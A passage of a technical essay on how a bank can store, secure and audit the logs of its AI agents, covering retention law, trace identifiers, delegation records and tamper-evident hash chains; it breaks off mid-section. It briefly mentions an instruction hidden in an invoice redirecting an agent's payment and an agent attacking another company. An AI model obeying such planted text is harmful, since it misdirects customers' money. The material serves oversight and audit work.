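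The objection is valid but fairly limited for the bank's agent logs. *Store and search logs at petabyte scale in your own infrastructure*, a Datadog blog post by Massot, Méndez and Boddula, lists Cribl, another company's collection tool, among the ways to send logs to the store. The bank depends more on Datadog for the features around the logs, such as the database monitoring that an engineer might consult in the same investigation. It also depends on Datadog to search the records, which Volk doesn't discuss. The records sit in the bank's storage as index files that Datadog's engine creates and reads, so if the bank cancels its subscription, it may own files it can't easily search. It can avoid this by having its collector write a second copy in a plain format from the start.

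### What a customer-managed key does

Under the third arrangement, the vendor keeps the records. Microsoft's *Azure Monitor customer-managed keys* describes this arrangement for Microsoft's logging service. Each block on disk is encrypted with a separate data key, which the service derives from an account key. The customer's key encrypts only the account key and stays in a vault that the customer controls. Every 6 to 60 seconds, the storage service sends the vault a new request to unlock the account key. If the customer withdraws permission, the service can no longer read the stored data.

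The key therefore lets the bank shut off access, but it doesn't hide the logs from the service while access is on, because the service has to decrypt records to answer a search. Elastic's *Use a customer-managed encryption key* describes a similar design and says the key can help against malicious insiders at the vendor and physical break-ins at a data centre, but is "not a complete security solution by itself". Microsoft also keeps the last 14 days of logs, and anything customers have searched recently, in a fast cache encrypted under its own keys, though revoking the customer's key deletes the cached copy.

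Revoking the key can make the bank lose logs. At Microsoft, revocation takes effect within an hour, after which the service drops all new log data and nobody can recover it. If the bank revoked its key because it suspected a break-in at the vendor, it would also stop recording what its agents do next, so it would need a second destination for its logs first. Elastic locks a customer's data within 30 minutes of revocation and resumes service if the customer restores the key. *Secure data with Enterprise Managed Encryption Keys*, from the logging vendor Splunk, warns that disabling or deleting the key means permanent loss of access to the data. An administrator's mistake with one key could therefore permanently lock the bank out of its whole archive.

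### Sizing the store

Most published estimates of how much telemetry agents produce come from companies that sell tools to manage it. Cribl's *Closing the blind spot* (2026) estimates 40 to 75 spans for a multi-step agent run and about 300 bytes for a span without message text. A span with the full prompt and response can be 50 to 100 times larger. Cribl calls its sizing model illustrative and tells readers to substitute their own measurements.

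Suppose the bank's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 60 spans each:

10,000 runs × 60 spans × 300 bytes = 180 MB a day

180 MB × 50 to 100 = 9 to 18 GB a day with full text

9 to 18 GB × 180 days ≈ 1.6 to 3.2 TB

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Datadog's *Cluster Sizing* puts typical log entries at between 500 bytes and 3 KB, and at 1 KB per span the records without text would come to 600 MB a day. The full-text figure may be too high because it assumes that every span carries a whole prompt, and many don't. It could also be too low. Cribl reports that some customers have logged 200 KB in one turn of a long session, because the software resends the conversation with every model call and a single file or search result can add 10 to 50 KB. Ten such turns in every run would produce 20 GB a day. The bank can replace these estimates with a measurement by recording one ordinary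 day with text capture on.

Disk space is cheap at this scale. Datadog says its engine compresses logs by a factor of five to eight, which would reduce 180 days of full text to between 0.2 and 0.65 TB. Storing that would cost less than $20 a month at $0.023 per gigabyte per month, Amazon's long-standing list price for standard storage in its Virginia region.

The software costs much more than the disks. Datadog's example of a small installation reserves 20 processors and 64 GiB of memory, before overhead, even though its rule of thumb for taking in logs is two processors for each terabyte a day and the bank would send less than a fiftieth of a terabyte a day. Searching logs can also take more computing power than recording them. In an example from ClickHouse, whose database many companies use for logs, a system that needs 10 processors to take in 100 MB a second needs another 90 to answer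 nine queries a second.

Vendors have designed these products for bigger customers. On the sign-up page for *CloudPrem*, an earlier preview of its BYOC product, Datadog asked for at least 50 TB of logs a day or a legal requirement to keep data in a particular place. The bank's agents would produce less than a two-thousandth of that volume. Microsoft offers customer-managed keys only to customers who commit to paying for at least 100 GB a day, more than five times the upper estimate for the bank. A separate store for agent records therefore makes little financial sense at this size, but adding them to a log store the bank already runs might cost very little.

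### Redaction and shorter retention for text

Disks are cheap, so the main reason to store less text is that it can leak and the law may require the bank to delete it. Datadog and Cribl sell tools that find personal data and passwords and mask them before the record is saved. Masking at that point gives the strongest protection because the sensitive text never reaches the archive, but the bank can't undo the masking later. If the tool blanks out account numbers, the bank can no longer show which account its agent chose to pay.

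A compromise is to replace each account number with a code that is always the same for that number, and keep the lookup table in a separate system that few people can open. An analyst could then see that the agent paid an account that appears nowhere else in the logs, but not whose account it is. An investigator with permission could look up the real number. The GDPR still treats the coded records as personal data, because the bank can reverse the code.

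The bank can also keep different records for different periods. Datadog's product allows a separate retention period for each index. The bank might keep span metadata for a year and full text for 30 days, and keep text that concerns a disputed payment until the dispute ends. Deleting text early is risky because many problems surface late. If a customer complained after six weeks, the bank would still have a record of which tools the agent called but would have deleted the invoice text the agent read.

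Moving old records to cheaper storage can put them on a tier the vendor has not validated, or reduce the organisation's control over them. Datadog has not validated its product for low-cost tiers such as Amazon's S3 Infrequent Access. Microsoft's cheaper Auxiliary plan doesn't support customer-managed keys, or the feature that lets customers approve or refuse access by Microsoft's engineers. A bank that moves its older logs to this plan to save money loses both controls over the records it keeps longest.

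### A duty to keep, and a duty to delete

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some of these records. Article 12 requires that "high-risk" AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds its own high-risk agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

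These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The agent that pays invoices probably falls outside both groups. An agent that assesses whether a person should get a loan would fall in the first group.

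Both retention duties apply only to logs "under their control", a phrase the Act doesn't define. If a platform vendor holds the only copy and deletes it on the vendor's schedule, a bank can argue that it never controlled the logs. That argument is weaker if the bank could have downloaded them, and it no longer applies once the bank has taken custody. After that, if a full disk or a careless deletion rule causes records to be lost, the bank itself has failed to keep them, so default settings and planning assumptions are worth checking. Datadog's suggested storage sizes assume 30 days of retention, and even a 180-day setting is slightly too short, because six calendar months contain between 181 and 184 days.

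The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can conflict with the GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and in many cases erase it when the person concerned asks. The minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for records that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims.

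Much of the conflict is about message text. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events but doesn't explicitly require every prompt and response. A bank could plausibly meet the minimum by keeping detailed metadata and deleting most text sooner. But under the Act, the logs are also meant to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A log showing only that a loan agent called its model and received 900 tokens would hardly help explain why the agent treated two applicants differently. For such an agent, the bank probably needs to keep at least the facts the model received and the decision it returned. The Act doesn't justify keeping every other conversation in case it proves useful.

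An agent's logs also record what the employees using it do, sometimes including each action they approved or rejected. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work account. The Court asked, among other things, whether the employer had warned him beforehand, how much it had read, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, works councils have a say when employers introduce technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

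An employer can often already read some of these records while the provider holds them, but repatriation makes workplace monitoring easier because the bank can join the records to its other staff data and search them without asking anyone outside. A security team may need to find the session in which a password leaked, but a manager has a much weaker reason to search the same archive for employees who seem to ask the agent too many basic questions. The bank therefore needs a log of who searched for whom and access rules that separate these uses.

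### Leaks and court orders

Customer records can be stolen from a vendor's suppliers as well as from the vendor itself, as the Mixpanel breach of November 2025 showed. Mixpanel supplied web analytics for the site where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset that included the names, email addresses, approximate locations, and account and organisation identifiers of OpenAI's API customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the attacker had obtained no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys.

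Repatriating agent logs would not have kept a customer's data out of that dataset. The dataset came from OpenAI's monitoring of its own website, which customers had to use even if they ran their own log stores. The breach does support a narrower argument for repatriation, because any outside company that holds a copy of the logs may have suppliers the customer has never assessed.

A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero data retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. Until then, OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion didn't apply to the API customers covered by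 the order, even though they had no part in the lawsuit.

Zero data retention would have helped such a customer, but an exported copy would not have. A customer-managed key offers less certain protection, since a vendor that can decrypt data to run a search can generally also decrypt it to comply with a court order. A judge can also order the bank to preserve or produce logs it holds itself, but the bank would then receive the order directly and could argue about its scope.

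A self-run log store can also expose records, as happened at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's ClickHouse databases without a password and take full control of it. The database contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz reported it. For DeepSeek's users, as for Mixpanel's victims, the failure was at another company that held records about them.

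Three incidents are too few to show which arrangement leaks more often. A large vendor is a more attractive target, because one break-in can expose many customers, but it also has specialists whose job is to catch open databases. A bank with a strong security team may well be as good at catching them. A small firm that quickly sets up a log database and turns on full text capture takes roughly the same risk as DeepSeek did.

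### When the store fails

The main practical objection to self-hosting is the staff it needs. Massot and colleagues, whose employer sells an alternative, write that adding machines to a conventional self-hosted store often means moving large amounts of data between disks, which is slow and affects performance. The complaint is familiar to engineers. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two people on call at all times. Salaries will far exceed the $20 a month for disks unless the organisation already has such a team and can add another store to its duties.

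BYOC removes only part of this work. LeMagIT notes that Datadog's version requires Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, which takes skill to operate. The customer also has to maintain the disks and the database that records where each file is. Datadog warns that its indexers stop taking in logs when their disks are full, and that a failed temporary disk can lose data. It recommends automated backups of the database, because without them the searchers might be unable to find the stored files. DataRobot argues that gaps in the telemetry collected during installation tend to remain once the system is in production.

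A more serious problem is a log store that depends on the system it monitors. When Amazon's S3 storage service failed in its Virginia region on 28 February 2017, Amazon could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard for about two hours, because the tool for updating it also relied on S3. A bank could make the same mistake by running its agents and their log store in the same cloud region, with the same login system. An outage that made the agents behave strangely could then also prevent the bank from recording what they did.

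Handing the logs to a vendor doesn't remove this risk. In March 2023 an automatic operating-system update disconnected many of Datadog's servers across several regions, and customers lost much of their monitoring for hours while their own systems were running normally. Datadog now offers customers a secondary site that they can switch to during a cloud outage (*DASH 2026 Operating at Scale*, 2026). A self-hosting bank can do something similar by putting its store in a separate region with separate credentials and having its collectors hold records on disk until the store comes back.

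The bank also needs a way to detect from outside its own systems that the records have stopped. The operating figures that BYOC customers send to Datadog can do this, because a sudden drop in the number of indexed events is visible even if the bank's own alerts have failed. A bank that runs its store entirely by itself could send the same count, without any message text, to an outside alerting service every minute. The bank would learn from the alert that recording had stopped, but any agents still working would leave no record until someone fixed the store.

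## Joining records across organisations

Even a log store that never fails holds only the bank's side of the disputed payment. The supplier that checked the payee details and the payment service that moved the money keep their own logs. To see the whole payment, an investigator has to match entries across all three sets of logs. Timestamps help only a little, because a payment service may handle hundreds of instructions in the same second. Companies usually solve this by passing an identifier with each request and writing it into their logs.

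### How a trace identifier crosses a boundary

Most modern tracing tools can send this identifier in a header called "traceparent". (Headers are the labelled fields that accompany a web request.) W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines the header as four fields joined by hyphens:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

The 00 is the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, a random number that stays the same for the whole task. The next 16 are the parent identifier, for the sender's own span. The last two characters hold flags. The current version defines only one, "sampled", which indicates that the sender may have recorded the request.

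Suppose the bank's agent sends this header with its question to the supplier. The supplier's tracing software checks the format and records the supplier's work under the same trace identifier, with the bank's span as its parent. When the supplier calls its own model provider, it passes on the trace identifier but replaces the bank's span identifier with its own. If every company does this, an investigator can rebuild the task as a tree by matching each parent identifier to a span in one of the companies' logs.

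If the supplier drops the header, its model provider starts a new trace with a new random identifier, and nothing links the two sets of records. A malformed header has the same effect, because the receiver discards it and starts a new trace. The supplier may also replace the identifier on purpose, since W3C lets a service restart a trace for privacy reasons, though it asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. Only the supplier can reconnect the two traces later, and only if it recorded both identifiers.

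A supplier can also forward the header unchanged without recording anything, as a simple proxy would. The model provider's span then attaches directly to the bank's, and the tree looks whole although the supplier is missing from it. If the supplier inserts its own span identifier but won't share the span, the model provider's record points to a parent that investigators can't find. This is better for them, because they can at least see that a step is missing.

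The sampled flag does not oblige a receiver to record anything. W3C treats it as a recommendation because, if it were binding, an attacker could set it on every request to a public service and run up the owner's tracing bill. An attacker could also reuse trace identifiers so that unrelated records appear to belong to the same trace. As a precaution, a receiver can continue traces only for known partners. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* describes a gateway that accepts the trace header from authenticated clients.

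### What the agent protocols specify

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A revision dated 28 July 2026 standardised how traces pass through MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The "traceparent" value now has a fixed name inside "_meta", the part of an MCP message that holds extra information. So does "baggage", another W3C format, which carries a list of labelled values with a request. Some MCP software already passed traces this way. With agreed names, a single trace can follow a tool call from the agent to the tool's server and on to whatever the server calls next.

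The convention in the Model Context Protocol's proposal covers the names and formats to use when software sends a trace, but the revision doesn't require anyone to send one. The protocol's changelog lists the convention among the minor changes.

The same revision removed MCP's own session identifier, so investigators can no longer use it to group calls. A tool's server used to issue this identifier when an agent's software first connected, and the software then had to attach it to every later request. A server that needs to remember something between calls can still issue its own reference, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary input. The revision also deprecates MCP's logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, although the old feature will keep working for at least a year.

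A common choice for messages between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and which has reached version 1.0. It usually runs over HTTP, so each request can carry the "traceparent" header, and the project's guidance for companies recommends sending it. Developers don't always follow this advice. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes an IT-operations system that uses A2A, but it lists passing the trace context between agents as a future improvement. Since even a team working with its own agents may not have connected their traces, the bank can't safely assume that its supplier has done so.

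### Why a trace does not show authority

If every company passes the header correctly, the bank can see which call led to which. But the customer wants to know what the agent did under a *delegation*, which is a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. A delegation can produce several traces, for example when a payment fails and the agent tries again the next morning, and more than one delegation can be involved in the same trace.

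Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary telemetry cannot, in general, show which actions belong to which delegation. Both work for Splunk, the logging vendor, which is part of Cisco. Their proof uses five objects:

- E is the set of recorded events, such as file reads and payments.
- R_causal ⊆ E × E is the set of causal links between events, which comes from the parent identifiers.
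- attr gives each event its attributes, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
- D is the set of delegations.
- R_auth ⊆ D × E is the authorisation relation, which pairs each delegation with the events that happened under it.

The bank can observe the first three. It can't observe R_auth, because the proof assumes that none of the attributes records the delegation.

The proposition is that two different authorisation relations can produce exactly the same telemetry. To prove it, take a log with at least two events, and two delegations, d1 and d2. Choose two different groups of events, S and S′, neither of which is empty or contains every event. Then define two possible histories:

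R_auth = {(d1, e) : e ∈ S} ∪ {(d2, e) : e ∈ E \ S}

R′_auth = {(d1, e) : e ∈ S′} ∪ {(d2, e) : e ∈ E \ S′}

In the first history, the events in S happened under d1 and all the others under d2. In the second, the events in S′ happened under d1 and the rest under d2. The histories differ because S and S′ differ, but the telemetry consists only of E, R_causal and attr, which are the same in both. The bank would have an identical log either way, so it can't use the log to determine which delegation each event happened under.

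Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with an agent that handles two delegations at once and leaves six events in two traces:

| Event | Tool and action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Drive, read a file | A |
| e2 | Slack, read a message | B |
| e3 | Drive, read a file | A |
| e4 | Confluence, read a page | B |
| e5 | Slack, post a message | B |
| e6 | Drive, write a file | A |

An investigator might assume that each trace is one delegation, which puts e1, e3 and e6 under d1 and the rest under d2. Mishra and Sharad's alternative is to group by tool and put all the Drive events under d1. The printed example contains a mistake, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A and the two groupings are therefore the same. Separating out the Slack events instead gives the intended contrast, with e2 and e5 in one delegation and e1, e3, e4 and e6 in the other.

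The two groupings differ only in where they place e4, the reading of a Confluence page. If e4 belongs with the Slack post, the agent may have copied an internal page into a chat channel as part of one job. If it belongs with the Drive files, the agent read the page and wrote the post in separate jobs. The log is consistent with both groupings, and with all the others among the 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways of dividing six events between two delegations so that each has at least one.

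The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If a log leaves out the delegation and nothing in the log depends on it, no one can recover the delegation from the log. Guesses can still often be right. For example, a bank whose agent finishes one job before starting the next can probably treat each trace as a delegation. The assumption fails if the bank issues a new credential for every grant and every tool logs which credential the agent used. The result matters most for agents that work on several jobs at once under one shared account.

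Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why stamping every event with a session or task number isn't enough. An agent that hands work to another agent, perhaps in another company's system, starts a separate session there. Retries can create several sessions under one grant. And a plain session number has no parent, so it can't show that the supplier's agent was using authority the bank's agent had passed on.

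### Delegation identifiers

Mishra and Sharad conclude that software has to record the delegation when the action happens. They set four requirements:

- Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
- The records keep authority separate from causation, so a delegation can span several traces and a trace can contain several delegations.
- A delegation created from another one records its parent, so a single search can find the original grant and everything that followed from it.
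- Different tools' records use the same basic terms for actions and resources.

In their design, a gateway between the agents and the tools creates the identifier when a logged-in person or service grants authority, and ties it to that person or service. It then attaches the identifier to each tool call and translates the tool's own name for the operation into a standard verb. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks the delegation as unknown, so investigators don't mistake faulty telemetry for an action that needed no grant. The gateway doesn't trust identifiers that agents make up, because an attacker who controlled an agent could otherwise label its actions with another customer's grant.

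The gateway writes its events in a format that Mishra and Sharad call a *common information model*. Each event must include the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the person behind the grant, the agent, the tool and the action. The basic actions are read, write, share and invoke. Optional fields cover the parent delegation, the trace, the resource and its sensitivity, and whether information left the organisation. The events contain no prompts or file contents, so the bank could keep them much longer than full text.

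Suppose the customer's instruction to pay the invoice becomes delegation d-17. The agent reads the customer file and issues a payment instruction, and both events carry that identifier. When the agent asks the supplier to check the account, the gateway creates d-18 with d-17 as its parent, and the supplier's lookup appears under d-18. A search for d-17 and its descendants finds all three events, even if the supplier's lookup ran in a different trace.

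The last event is the hard one, because the supplier has to accept an identifier created by the bank and record it in its own log. "Baggage" can carry the identifier across, but the supplier also needs a signature or some other proof that the bank issued it. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose sending the delegation identifier, its parent and the trace context together when work passes between organisations. Under their design, an agent could not delegate more authority than it had. The design has no experimental results yet.

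Mishra and Sharad ran experiments, mostly to measure how badly investigators would do without delegation identifiers. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of work: an agent reading from several tools in parallel, agents starting other agents, and an agent repeatedly retrying after failures. By default, only 60 to 80 per cent of events carried trace identifiers.

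They then tried three ways to recover each delegation's events. The first grouped events by trace, and the second grouped them by time, using windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes. The third was a hybrid that combined trace, session, time, user, agent and tool. The table gives the median results.

| | Parallel reads | Agents starting agents | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causal chains in one delegation | 35 | 1 | 55 |
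| Share of its events found by trace | 6% | 100% | 4% |
| Share found by time window | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share found by hybrid method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Possible groupings, by trace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible groupings, by time window | 169 | 10,856 | 130 |
| Possible groupings, by hybrid method | 1,543 | 107,718 | 1,107 |

Grouping by trace gave a single, definite answer in every column, but for parallel reads that answer typically left out 94 per cent of the delegation's events. The scores for agents starting agents were perfect because each delegation in the set-up happened to produce one connected trace, which real handoffs between companies may not do.

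The time-window and hybrid methods look much better, but the measure is generous to them. It counts how many of a delegation's events a method finds, with no penalty for including other people's. A method that put the whole log in one pile would score 100 per cent. The large numbers of possible groupings suggest that the other methods leave a lot unresolved. Time windows also did worse in the least favourable cases, finding 79 per cent or less for one in twenty delegations with parallel reads. (Mishra and Sharad's discussion assigns this figure and the 10,856 to different methods from the ones in their results table, which is the basis for the numbers given here.)

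Delegation identifiers scored perfectly by construction, because the gateway had written the right answer on each event it saw and the search read it back. The useful measurements are of overhead. In a small trial with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the new fields added 247 bytes to a 341-byte event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. If all 600,000 of the bank's daily spans carried them, they would add about 148 MB a day. By the researchers' own count, a typical investigative question took 6 to 14 joining and translating steps without the identifiers and 1 to 3 with them. The searches ran at about the same speed either way.

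A delegation identifier shows whose authority an agent used, but not whether that person wanted the result. If an instruction hidden in the invoice makes the agent pay a different account, the payment still appears under the customer's delegation. The gateway also can't record calls that bypass it. An employee can try to hide a large job by splitting it into many small grants, but the bank can still search for everything done under that employee's name.

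### Copying the records or sending the question

Shared identifiers make a join possible, but someone still has to bring the matching records together. The companies could copy all their logs to one store, which would make searches fast and preserve the records if a partner later deleted its own. But whoever ran the store would gain custody of every company's confidential text, which is what the bank was trying to avoid when it repatriated its logs.

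The alternative is *federated search*, in which each company searches its own records and returns only the results. The records stay in each company's custody, but the answer depends on every partner's system being available and on how long each partner keeps its logs. A compromise is to copy only identifiers and times into a shared index and leave the text where it is. Investigators could use the index to see which companies to ask, but it would also reveal which companies work together.

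Deutsche Telekom's *Monitoring dataspaces in multi-cloud Kubernetes* describes a working form of federated search across several clouds and the company's own machines. Each environment writes its logs and metrics to its own storage in the same cloud and region. A central dashboard queries these stores when a user requests data. The environments accept connections only from the dashboard's fixed network addresses, and its credentials for their storage are read-only. A bank with subsidiaries in two countries could use much the same design.

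The results still have to leave the region to appear on the central dashboard. A broad enough query could export much of a log that the rules were meant to keep there, so the bank would need to limit the size and content of results as well as where it stores the originals. Access control is also uneven. Deutsche Telekom restricts which teams can query which environments, and each site's log store requires a separate login. But Thanos, the software that searches metrics across sites, has no fine-grained controls for individual users.

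The account includes no measurements and covers metrics and logs but not traces. It describes sites under one central monitoring team. A supplier is unlikely to give the bank standing permission to read its entire log store, so each search request between companies needs a check.

### One query over three organisations

The bank's investigator starts with the bank's own records, which show that the payment belongs to delegation d-17. The agent sent its question to the supplier at 10:04:02.0, received the answer at 10:04:03.0 and sent the payment instruction at 10:04:06. The bank's search service then sends the supplier and the payment service a signed request containing the relevant identifiers, the period, the fields the bank wants and the reason for asking. The partners don't need the customer's name to search.

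Each partner confirms that the request came from the bank and that the identifier belongs to work the partner did for the bank. Without the second check, anyone who found an identifier in a leaked log could use it to fetch another company's records. Each partner then decides which fields to release. The supplier might release the account it looked up and its verdict, but withhold its agent's prompts because they reveal how its checks work.

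Suppose the payment service returns its record and the supplier returns nothing. The supplier may never have received the request, or it may have deleted the log after 30 days, refused access or had a server down. Anthropic's "404 Not Found" reply is similarly ambiguous. The supplier's reply should therefore include a status that distinguishes these cases, and the bank should mark the answer as partial until the supplier's record arrives. The bank can also check its partners' records against its own for gaps.

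Clocks cause another problem. The supplier's log might show the question arriving at 10:03:58.4 and the answer leaving at 10:03:59.2, several seconds before the bank asked anything. A search for events between 10:04:00 and 10:05:00 would miss both entries. The bank can estimate the error by comparing the two ends of the exchange:

Arrival at the supplier minus departure from the bank: 58.4 − 62.0 = −3.6 seconds

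Departure from the supplier minus arrival at the bank: 59.2 − 63.0 = −3.8 seconds

Average: −3.7 seconds

The supplier's clock is therefore about 3.7 seconds slow. The exchange took 1.0 second by the bank's clock, including 0.8 seconds inside the supplier, which leaves 0.2 seconds for travel in both directions. If neither clock drifted noticeably during the exchange, the estimate of the clock difference is wrong by at most half the travel time, or 0.1 seconds. An event that the supplier logged at 10:03:58.9 happened at about 10:04:02.6 by the bank's clock. Where the trace has parent identifiers, the investigator can work out which request led to which without using the clocks.

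Even matching records may use different units or definitions. The bank might record the amount as 8,000 pounds and the payment service as 800,000 pence. "Accepted" might mean that the service received the instruction, or that the money arrived. IBM's IT-operations system uses language models to map one product's fields to another's, so that users can search several products from one place. Its developers used another model to judge those mappings because they had no reference answers to check them against. For a disputed payment, a person who knows both systems should check the fields that matter.

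### What aggregates can show

Organisations can answer many questions without sharing individual records. For example, if the bank and its partners want to know whether failed payee checks are becoming more common across all their customers, each could share a monthly count and keep the underlying events to itself.

Counts can still give people away. If one query covers all customers and another covers all customers except one, the difference is that customer's count. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. For two sets of records, D and D′, that differ by one record, a method M has to satisfy

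Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible answers. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and needs more noise.

With ε = 0.5, the standard method adds noise that stays within about 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time. That hardly matters for a total of 1,200 failed checks. But if the investigator asks how many times this agent paid this account at 10:04, the true answer is 0 or 1, and the noise hides which. An investigator who began with even odds that the payment happened could never be more than about 62 per cent sure of it from that answer.

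More noise or cleverer queries won't get around this, because the guarantee rules out any answer that settles whether one record exists. Repeating a query makes the answer clearer but weakens the protection. Ten such queries can bring the total to ε = 5, which raises the limiting factor from 1.65 to 148, so partners need to cap the total ε. If one agent run can add 60 events to a count, hiding the whole run takes 60 times as much noise as hiding one event, with errors of up to about 360 in 95 per cent of cases.

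The companies can therefore use aggregates to spot signs of a problem, such as a sudden rise in failed checks, but they still need to exchange identifiable records to find out what one agent did.

### What shared identifiers give away

The main objection to shared identifiers is that they expose business relationships. If the supplier and the payment service both log the bank's trace identifier, anyone who sees both logs, such as a monitoring vendor they share, can tell that both companies worked on the same transaction. W3C acknowledges that a service could link requests from one transaction and infer things about who sent them, but calls the privacy concerns "theoretical rather than practical". Doty (2020), following up an earlier review by W3C's privacy group, thought that the risks were entirely feasible and that the standard seemed to discourage some protections against them.

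The concern also applies to a company's internal systems. According to a draft on network management from the internet standards body IETF (2024), outsiders could use trace headers to infer a map of a managed network. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) requires a revision of the standard to reduce its privacy risks. But the measures it anticipates involve asking users for consent, which wouldn't help a bank hide which suppliers it uses.

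Delegation identifiers reveal more than trace identifiers because they last longer. A partner that sees d-17 on fifty requests over a month learns that all fifty came from one grant, and perhaps how that customer's business is going.

One option is to give each partner a different pseudonym. The bank can run d-17 through a keyed hash, using a separate key for each partner. A keyed hash produces a random-looking code that only someone with the key can reproduce. The supplier and the payment service then have different codes for the same delegation and can't match them directly, but the bank can still search for both. The bank has to hash the trace identifier the same way, or partners could use it to link their logs. Even then, two partners that compare logs might recognise a payment of an unusual amount at the same moment. The bank also becomes the only party that can join the records, so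 an outside investigator has to rely on its cooperation.

Companies can also disclose the links between their records on request. Each company keeps a private list that matches the identifiers it received to those it sent on, and reveals a single line when there is a dispute. This exposes very little in normal times. But tracing a record through four companies may take three separate requests, and the search can fail if one company has deleted its list. The companies therefore need to agree in advance how long to keep the lists and how quickly to answer requests.

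The two replies work well together for planned partnerships, but a company that an agent attacks may not know whom to ask. Hugging Face had this problem in 2026, when nothing standard in the attack traffic identified OpenAI. A random-looking code would not have helped unless it came with the name of the company that issued it. Sending the bank's name reveals little when the receiver already knows the bank is its customer. If the supplier passes the request to another company, it can replace the bank's name with its own, and an investigator can follow the names back one company at a time.

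## Showing that self-held logs are complete and unaltered

Anyone investigating the disputed payment has to rely heavily on the bank's own log, and the bank has a stake in the outcome and administrator access to the records. If its agent paid the wrong account, an employee could later change the account number in the record, and in an ordinary database nobody outside would notice. Honest banks have this problem too, because outsiders can't tell an untouched log from an edited one.

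A log can fail as evidence in four ways. Someone can alter a record, delete it, or back-date it, for example by writing an approval after the payment and giving it an earlier time. The software may also never record the event. Cryptography can expose the first three failures, but it does almost nothing about events that were never logged.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives organisations that deploy agents the job of protecting logs and making tampering evident. But when Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay*, they found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, which the software adds to but doesn't rewrite, and the other thirteen had no such log.

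### Chaining the records

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. The common SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same code, a change of one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. In a *hash chain*, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

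Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the disputed payment is record 500. If someone changes its account number, h_500 no longer matches the record, and correcting h_500 means h_501 no longer matches. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at or just after the altered record. The software must write each record in the same form every time, because "8000" and "8000.0" have different hashes.

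*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) adapted it for a machine that an intruder might later take over. In their scheme, the machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and destroys the old key. An intruder who steals the current key can't recover the earlier keys, and so can't forge earlier entries. A separate trusted machine holds the first key so that someone can check the log later. If the bank runs that machine as well, the scheme still protects the log against intruders, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the bank alters the log itself.

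A plain hash chain also leaves its last entry unprotected, because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the last.

The more serious weakness is that the bank can change record 500 and recompute every hash after it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per event for recording. At that rate, redoing a whole day of the bank's 600,000 spans would take about half a minute.

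### Proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking a chain from the start takes every record in it, which is a lot to hand over when the dispute concerns one payment. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much smaller. With four records, the software first hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

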